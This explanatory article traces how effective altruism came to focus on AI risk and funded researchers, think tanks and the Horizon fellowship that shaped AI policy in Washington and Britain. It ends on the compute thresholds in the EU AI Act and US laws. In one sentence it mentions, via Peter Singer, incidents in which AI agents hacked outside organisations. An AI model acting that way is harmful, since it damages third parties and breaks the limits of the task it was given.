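# Effective altruism's influence on AI regulation and the credibility of AI safety proposals

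## What effective altruism is and why it turned to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. It formed in the late 2000s around charity research and a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income, and at first it focused mainly on disease and poverty in poor countries. Many members and donors later came to see artificial intelligence as one of the gravest dangers to humanity, and they funded much of the research, staff and campaigning behind proposals to regulate it. By September 2026, that work had made the movement a target for the US government. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe a series of hostile statements by Trump administration officials, including a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not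 effective altruism".

### Origins

Effective altruism's philosophical root is an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to pull the child out, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so a person ought also to save a child abroad if the sacrifice is similar. He restated the argument in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), with malaria nets as the everyday equivalent of wading in. The conclusion depends on a factual premise as well as a moral one, namely that a donor's money saves lives far away at a price an ordinary person can pay.

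Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld faced that factual question while they were working in finance and looking for somewhere to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, private foundations refused to share what they had learned about charities. In 2007 they left their jobs and, with $300,000 from former coworkers, started GiveWell to research charities full time and publish the results. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP, in a 2026 explainer carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, that existing attempts to evaluate charities had looked at things like overheads and executive pay. The newcomers instead asked how much good a charity did.

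In Mounk's interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill described the core idea as asking how one person can do the most good with their time or money, and then doing it. He distinguished this from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall. Mounk objected that many donors don't set out to do the most good, but give because they love their home town or believe in their church. MacAskill agreed that people have such motives but argued that they should also have an impartial one, especially if they earn a middling income in a rich country. He also said that work whose results are hard to measure can do even more good than saving a child's life for a few thousand dollars. Accepting that claim gives the movement reason to support causes beyond those with easily measured results, such as malaria nets.

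Much of EA's interest in AI came from the rationalists, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was arguing as early as the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. The Standard notes that the two communities overlap heavily in members and ideas. When MacAskill and other EA philosophers began to write about humanity's long-run future, the rationalists already thought AI might end it. Many effective altruists went on to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Nolan and Forlini attribute to a belief in both AI's promise and its capacity for harm. Some members needed persuading. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP in an article published by Khaleej Times as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the new cause had at first been "a little bit off-putting" to him and that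 he now thinks he was wrong.

### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes on scale (how much harm the problem does), neglectedness (how little money and work already goes to it) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). The three fit together as a product:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

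The first factor is scale, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness; the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness matters because additional money usually does less good as a problem receives more funding. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical about malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the districts with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to districts with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. For a donor who gives after the first $1 million has been provided, the relevant figure is $8,000 per life saved.

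AI safety scored well on neglectedness when hardly anyone worked on it, and Singer still cites it as a neglected cause that effective altruists took up before ChatGPT. That score falls as funding grows, because each large grant makes the next dollar a smaller addition to the total.

When the outcome is uncertain, effective altruists use expected value. *A dangerous calculation*, a critical article in New Humanist, explains this with a poker hand, whose expected value is the amount in the pot multiplied by the chance of winning it. For a charity, lives saved take the place of the money in the pot.

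The figures in this comparison are invented. One project spends $1 million on malaria prevention and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. Another spends $1 million on research that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, the research saves an expected 8 billion × 0.0000001 = 800 lives, four times as many. If the research lowered the probability by only one in a hundred million, it would save an expected 80 lives, less than half as many as malaria prevention.

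| Cut in extinction risk from $1 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 40 million | 200 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12,500 |

The two projects tie at one in 40 million. Nobody can measure whether a research grant falls above or below that figure, so ranking the two projects is a matter of judgement.

The malaria figure is uncertain too, but much less so. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for nets, or about 180 to 290 lives per million dollars. GiveWell warns that its estimates are often highly uncertain. Still, researchers can revise them by running trials of nets and medicines, and no such trials are possible for extinction.

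*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), an Economist editorial republished by the Hindustan Times, makes a similar complaint. It argues that the margins of error in such calculations are enormous, and that extinction is so bad that in crude arithmetic even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today. A defender can reply that people who refuse to do the calculation still have to make the judgement. In the example, a donor who wants to save the most lives and picks malaria is acting as if the research were worth less than one in 40 million.

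The tiny probabilities don't have to come from exotic assumptions either. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 1 percent, and $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. That would reduce the risk by one in ten thousand, or one in ten million for each of a thousand equally effective $1 million grants. If the same billion would remove only a thousandth of the risk, each grant would reduce it by one in a hundred million. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still rank the projects in opposite orders, because they disagree about whether the work does any good. The work could even do harm. The Economist's editorial observes that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic in the belief that people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and that they probably sped up its development by adding competitors.

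At odds of one in ten million, the research project will almost certainly save nobody. Ranking it above 200 lives that a donor can more or less count on saving requires what economists call risk neutrality, which is indifference between a near-certain benefit and a tiny chance of a vast one. A donor can accept the numbers and still not be risk-neutral.

### Longtermism

The 800 lives in the example are all people alive now. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, and they also count people not yet born. On that view, the loss from extinction includes the 8 billion people alive now and everyone who would have come after. Longtermists are most concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

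Adding a trillion future people to the illustrative example makes a one-in-100-million cut in risk worth more than 10,000 expected lives. Without them, the same cut was worth less than malaria prevention. The break-even point falls from one in 40 million to about one in 5 billion. Under longtermism, the case for AI work therefore holds even for people who are very pessimistic about whether the work will succeed.

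It does so by bringing in other quantities that nobody can check, such as how many future people there would be and whether humanity, having survived this century, would survive the next ones. If another disaster followed soon after, most of the trillion would drop out of the calculation. It also assumes that a person's never coming to exist is a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers dispute. Someone who thinks morality concerns only people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, can leave out the trillion and go back to 800 or 80.

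Many people who work on AI think concern for people now living is enough to justify the effort, without any appeal to future generations, if the chance of disaster within those people's lifetimes is more than minute and somebody can do something about it. Singer supports AI safety work on this basis in his 2026 essay, citing warnings from AI developers and recent incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. He adds that he is not an "AI doomer", a hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Many members of the public are worried too. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

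Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 EA Survey. Respondents who endorsed longtermism, risk neutrality, or low-probability, high-impact projects tended to give AI risks a higher priority, while those who deferred to mainstream experts tended to give them a lower one. These findings are correlations. Effective altruists are also less uniformly enthusiastic about longtermism than outsiders assume. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes another survey, in which they gave lukewarm answers on whether they welcomed the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and whether those causes should be its primary focus. A good part of the movement's case for AI rules may well hold, then, even if an objection to longtermism is right.

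### Size, politics and priorities

EA has no membership list. Singer speaks of tens of thousands of people. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, counts the users of its own programmes by how deeply they engage. *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) gives the totals for 2025. About 58,000 people did at least something exploratory, such as reading three or more pages of the Centre's website. Of these, about 10,000 engaged repeatedly and 4,900 had begun to take substantial steps, measured mainly by attendance at an EA Global conference. The Centre separately counted about 2,700 people from its programmes who went on to jobs it considers high-impact. Engagement rose by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. The decline followed the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been the movement's best-known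 donor.

The latest survey of members, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, dates from 2024 and drew roughly 2,000 responses. Nolan and Forlini report that 70 percent of respondents placed themselves on the left, including the centre-left, and only 4.5 percent on the right. Since 2022, the share on the centre-left has grown while the share further left has fallen. They also report that 68.8 percent of respondents were men, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32.4.

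About 70 percent of respondents each rated AI risks and global health and poverty as a top or near-top priority, with AI slightly ahead as the single top choice, according to Ballan. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 35.0 percent to longtermist causes, 36.6 percent to near-term causes that help humans and 24.3 percent to near-term causes that help animals. Global health dominated the early surveys, from 2015 on, but only AI risks and animal welfare have steadily risen in priority since then.

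These percentages describe only the people who answered. Nobody knows the movement's true composition, and Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, which covers the surveys' methods, warns that non-response is high and probably differs between groups. The most engaged members are probably the most likely to fill in a long questionnaire, and Ballan reports that engagement is by far the strongest predictor of priorities, with highly engaged respondents rating AI higher and global health lower. The survey therefore probably overstates how much the loosely attached majority cares about AI.

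Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in the Khaleej Times article that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. For example, Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, announced in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that it would add $175 million to the more than $1 billion it had already committed to GiveWell's recommendations.

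### Three kinds of tie to the movement

Effective altruism (EA) has no membership roll, so it is easy to call almost anyone a member. "EA-affiliated" can mean that a person identifies with EA, that a group takes money from EA donors, or that a person or group merely shares staff, friends or ideas with the movement.

MacAskill clearly identifies with effective altruism, since he helped found the movement and speaks for its ideas in public. But even self-identification misses some people, because someone can attend the conferences and give away a tenth of their income without calling themselves an effective altruist. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit and attended EA Global in New York in October 2026, told AFP that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement".

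GiveWell has very close ties to EA money. Open Philanthropy's *About Us* states that the main funders of Coefficient Giving are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and their foundation began as a partnership with GiveWell. But GiveWell's four top charities deal with malaria, vitamin A deficiency and childhood vaccination, so these ties are not evidence of its position on AI regulation.

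Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, but he has personal and intellectual ties to it. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, once shared a home with him, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. AFP describes Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who has since distanced himself from it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, came to be associated with EA in a different way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning about AI. DataRepublican recalls in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a hostile account, that critics then "followed the money", found nonprofits such as METR, and kept finding EA among those who wanted AI development to slow. Grant records can show who paid for an evaluator's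 work, but not that its staff identify with EA, let alone that its test results are wrong.

Much of the argument over AI rules depends on which kind of tie to effective altruism (EA) the speaker means. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said that organisations tied to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. If the charge is about belief, the evidence is what people at those organisations say and write, which may not be what the accuser expects. Olvera (2026), a sympathetic participant, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, even in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone. If the charge is about dependence on donors, the evidence is in budgets, particularly what share of an organisation's income one donor supplies and whether the organisation could survive without it. If it is about shared staff,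 the evidence is who worked where and what decisions they could influence there. A family connection or an old flatshare does not by itself settle any of these questions.

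## How donors' money became staff and expertise in government

A donor can't directly place an informed adviser in a senator's office, so effective altruists worried about AI have done it through intermediaries. Most of the money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, and staff at Coefficient Giving choose among causes and recommend grants. The grantees train researchers, publish reports and brief officials, and some also pay the salaries of people who work inside government. People at each stage have some freedom to do things the donor would not have done.

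### From grants to people

In the early years the foundation paid mostly for training. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the AI safety field was tiny when the foundation began funding it in 2015, so it backed training programmes and young research centres and let them choose their own approaches. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students connected with Stanford were running as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 scholars at a time. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time on AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes.

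Policy grants followed a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists scholarships, advice for people planning careers in AI policy, and training and advice for governments and companies. One recipient was GovAI, a research institute that publishes analysis for decision-makers and trains people to work in the institutions those decision-makers run, which are short of experts. In 2025, its researchers received a growing number of requests for expert input, including from AI companies writing their own safety policies.

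Several new think tanks opened in Washington in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a pressing subject for Congress. Matsakis (2023) traced their funding in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Open Philanthropy had given the research organisation Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance, and Rethink Priorities was funding the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Open Philanthropy later funded the institute directly. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the text of a 2025 grant of $11.5 million over two years.

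Two other newcomers had personal ties to EA but did not appear on the EA foundations' grant lists. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, told Matsakis that he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson had co-directed a project to start EA student groups at every college, though by 2023 he was distancing himself from the movement. He launched the AI Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and within about two months it had met with two dozen lawmakers.

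### How much the donors give

By October 2023, according to Matsakis, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Its giving has since sped up. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to all its causes combined, and its grants for technical AI safety research rose to $157 million, from $46 million in 2024.

None of these is a total for AI policy, and subtraction doesn't produce a reliable one. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers and funders, puts the foundation's public grants for all AI safety work in 2025 at about $400 million. Subtracting the $157 million for technical research would leave about $240 million for policy, training and everything else. But the digest counts only 226 grants, while Coefficient Giving says its technical team alone made more than 200. The two counts probably cover different things, since otherwise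 only about two dozen grants would make up the remaining $240 million.

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the digest, the fund gave $35 million across 89 grants in 2025, a total that again covers both research and policy. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. The digest's estimates for the larger funders follow.

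| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
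| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |

Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation are not EA organisations. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, also funds work that speeds up AI's capabilities. Coefficient Giving outspent it on safety by about forty to one in 2025. If the forecasts are right, the OpenAI Foundation, an AI company's own nonprofit, will be the third-largest safety funder in 2026 and one of the main alternatives to EA money.

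The forecasts may be wrong. Coefficient Giving warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, which is hard to reconcile with a jump from $400 million to $1 billion. The rows also overlap a little, because some funders give to each other.

Only part of this money pays for work related to government. Longview is one of the funders of that work. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of Longview's public funds, the fund's 2025 grants went partly to groups that recruit and prepare people for government jobs in AI.

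### The Horizon fellowship

Reporters have looked most closely at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in Washington. In 2019, its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, was hiring staff for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that some applicants knew the technology very well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

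Zwetsloot had no legal entity of his own, so Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon. Open Philanthropy announced a first class of 15 fellows to work on AI or biosecurity at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It then gave Horizon grants to launch as a separate organisation.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They need subject expertise but not policy experience. Successful applicants train part time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo. In April and May they talk to possible hosts. Fellows decide which offices to pursue, and Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all fellows find a place.

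Horizon pays its fellows' salaries. Junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, get $78,000; fellows get $130,000, and senior fellows get at least $190,000. Everyone also receives $17,000 in place of benefits. The host pays none of this and gets a full-time staff member for six months or a year, sometimes longer. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A follow-up investigation by the Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

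The host also supervises the fellow and sets the work, which need not involve catastrophic risk. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had studied how to audit AI tools for equity, and that one had helped the health department run its free COVID test programme. But Horizon's terms do not bar fellows from working on AI legislation. Politico reported in a 2023 investigation that an Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among the things fellows would do.

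Horizon's conflict rules bar money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes. Horizon also says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a fundraising site. These rules would stop a donor from buying support for a particular bill, but not from funding AI expertise in general because he expects well-informed staff to favour regulation. The second aim is closer to what an AI safety foundation would hope for.

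### What reporters found, and the replies

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first cohort. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just unveiled a plan to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. At least two fellows appeared in photographs of a closed Senate forum where senators met technology executives and researchers.

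The offices played down the fellows' roles. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research, and that the committee had since hired the fellow full time. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

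Horizon and its funder, Open Philanthropy, denied steering the fellows. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it.

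Bordelon found a document that seems to conflict with this. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts. In the same document, it said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page omitted the line about shared interests. A formal screen may not matter much, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to apply. EA's opportunities board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, though university careers offices such as Binghamton's also advertise the programme.

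The harder argument was about who should be allowed to pay the fellows. According to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He thought Horizon's fellows had a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine answered that neither Open Philanthropy nor its funders sought financial gain.

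Stretton's rule would affect many programmes besides Horizon's. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity that presumably has views on health policy, runs a programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. Under a strict version of the rule, its fellows could not work on health bills, and Horizon's could not work on AI, the subject offices want them for. A narrower rule against financial interests would not affect most of these programmes, and the argument over Horizon would then depend on how one judges its funder's links to AI companies.

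David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows come from. Horizon meets only part of this demand. It publishes its fellows' names and placements, but its funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, about two-fifths of the total. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on gifts from donors not named in public filings. The filings therefore don't show how much of Horizon's income ultimately comes from people in or near EA, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share still came from Open Philanthropy.

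At least one of Horizon's named donors comes from outside the effective altruism movement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund among Horizon's early supporters. Joe Lonsdale is a technology investor and a prominent conservative.

### Fellowships with other sponsors

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out to Bordelon that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, place technical fellows in Congress. TechCongress, the closest match, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices over about a decade, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Its founder, Travis Moore, modelled it on the Robert Wood Johnson programme after struggling to find experts when he was a congressional aide.

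These programmes are not wholly independent points of comparison, because Horizon helps to fund some of them. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Horizon's own donors may therefore indirectly pay part of the salary of an aide from a scientific society. The Federation of American Scientists also has its own fellows in AI safety policy. Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes projects that range from better evaluation of frontier models for government use to stronger protection against biological threats.

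Company money also reaches Congress through scientific societies. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed a small group of AI fellows in Senate offices with support from technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Stretton's objection is stronger against these companies than against a foundation, because they have a direct commercial interest in the rules. But senators can easily recognise and discount that interest, and may find a foundation's worldview harder to spot, particularly if their office has never heard of the foundation.

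Companies mostly use lobbyists, and spend far more on them than Horizon spends on fellows. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation. But unlike lobbyists, who get meetings, fellows work in a senator's office for months and answer the senator's questions.

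Offices accept this help because they are short-staffed. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with its own fellowship for conservative staff, says aides keep coming to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no further direction. Companies are happy to brief such offices, and some offices would rely on them more without Horizon's fellows.

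### Whether the fellows changed any rules

Fellows can shape official texts. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow in the office of the Speaker of the House, told Roll Call that she helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander spent his TechCongress year with the Senate Small Business Committee, where he worked on proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme. At least one of Horizon's fellows has probably done similar work.

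Showing that a fellow changed an AI bill takes more evidence, such as two drafts to compare, an email, or a witness's account. Neither Bordelon nor the 2025 follow-up in the Washington Examiner produced any of these. The follow-up found suggestive details in Horizon's profiles of its fellows. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls", meaning limits on sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. Another had studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Many effective altruists favour such controls.

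While a Horizon fellow was working in the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, Banks's staff drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the GAIN AI Act.

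The fellow may have suggested the controls, but national security hawks want much the same ones for their own reasons, and a Republican senator who was already tough on China didn't need an effective altruist to suggest them. Influence is also hard to infer because fellows seek out offices that care about their subject, and offices pick fellows who suit their plans. Horizon fellows would therefore probably end up in offices working on AI bills even if they had no effect on the bills. Fellows also disagree with one another. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some are sceptical of export controls and of EA, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

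The fellowship may have its larger effect later, through fellows' careers. Horizon says that over 90 percent of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to the institute, earlier put the figure at 100 percent. For TechCongress, Moore puts the share at two-thirds, counting jobs in nonprofits as well as public service. A former fellow who becomes a committee's permanent AI expert will work on many bills, on a public salary. The donor no longer has power over them, though its money may be the reason they work there.

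### RAND and Georgetown

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on the first fellows. Bordelon reports that it gave CSET $55 million before the centre's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and that it supplied almost all of the centre's funding. RAND, a much older research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity.

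Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and then became RAND's chief executive, with discretion over how to spend both of the 2023 grants. Bordelon calls him a luminary in the effective altruist community. EA money and people with EA ties have thus played a large part in both of the institutions that officials consult, though both institutions say that funders have no influence on their findings. A CSET spokeswoman added that some of its researchers stress the harms AI already does.

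In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon describes as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he wanted discretion because the plan was unfinished. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his own fright about the technology.

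In this case, the attempt to shape legislation is documented, including roughly how many people saw the draft, but its effect is much less clear. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also urged Congress to adopt it, so the idea could have reached them from more than one source. Congress never enacted licensing.

RAND seems to have had more effect on the executive branch. The Washington Examiner quotes Matheny as telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Among other things, it required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Matheny was well placed to know, and the timing fits. But he was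 a chief executive telling his own staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a paragraph to confirming what officials already planned. Still, this is stronger evidence of influence on an official text than any in the reporting on Horizon's fellows.

In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up a federal AI safety institute. They questioned how it was choosing outside groups to fund for AI safety research. RAND was reportedly one of the expected recipients.

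### The British route

Britain brought AI safety researchers into government more directly. In 2023 ministers set up a publicly funded taskforce on advanced AI, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and recruited specialists to work for the government. That November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The taskforce became a permanent body, now called the AI Security Institute.

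Just before the summit, Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with EA and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. He gave no supporting names or numbers. The government was paying for the taskforce, so his claim is about what the researchers believed and whom they knew. Donors may have paid for some of their earlier training, as they have for the MATS alumni who now work in government institutes, but a British minister who disliked an adviser's advice could replace the adviser without losing someone whose salary donors paid.

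British ministers also dealt with pay, which is one reason American offices turn to outside sponsors. Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual civil service salary limits so that it can attract specialists. Congress had its own technical advisers from 1972 until the 1990s in the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, questions why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise. He says Congress has the power to hire its own experts but doesn't seem to want to.

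## The rules the movement's researchers proposed and what became law

Lawmakers who want to make advanced AI safer have been choosing from a fairly small set of proposals. EA-funded researchers have written about nearly all of them, usually with people from AI companies and universities, though some of the ideas are much older than the movement. The less demanding proposals, which require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, are now law in the European Union and several American states. Neither the EU nor any American state has adopted the most demanding one, which would require a licence to build or release a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time).

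The main federal rules with legal force are export controls on chips. Tam's late-2026 guide for businesses, *United States*, describes the rest of the federal approach as largely voluntary, including the White House accord that technology companies signed in September. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or a way to shut models down, but Congress has passed none of them.

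### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. Models trained with more computation are generally more capable, so lawmakers use the threshold as an indirect way to identify models that might be dangerous before anyone has tested them.

Two numbers are enough to estimate it. A model's parameters are the adjustable values that store what it has learned, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. Each token costs roughly six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Therefore:

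Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta used almost four times as much computation to train its model as the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and a little over a third of the threshold in the order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. California and New York also use the higher threshold, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

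| Legal text | Line (operations) | A model at 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Above | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| 2023 US order | 10²⁶ | Below | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Below | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Below | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Biden's order required less. It used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about training runs above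 10²⁶ operations, their security measures and the results of their safety tests, but companies did not need permission to train or release a model. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, because a small specialised model might help someone to design a pathogen.

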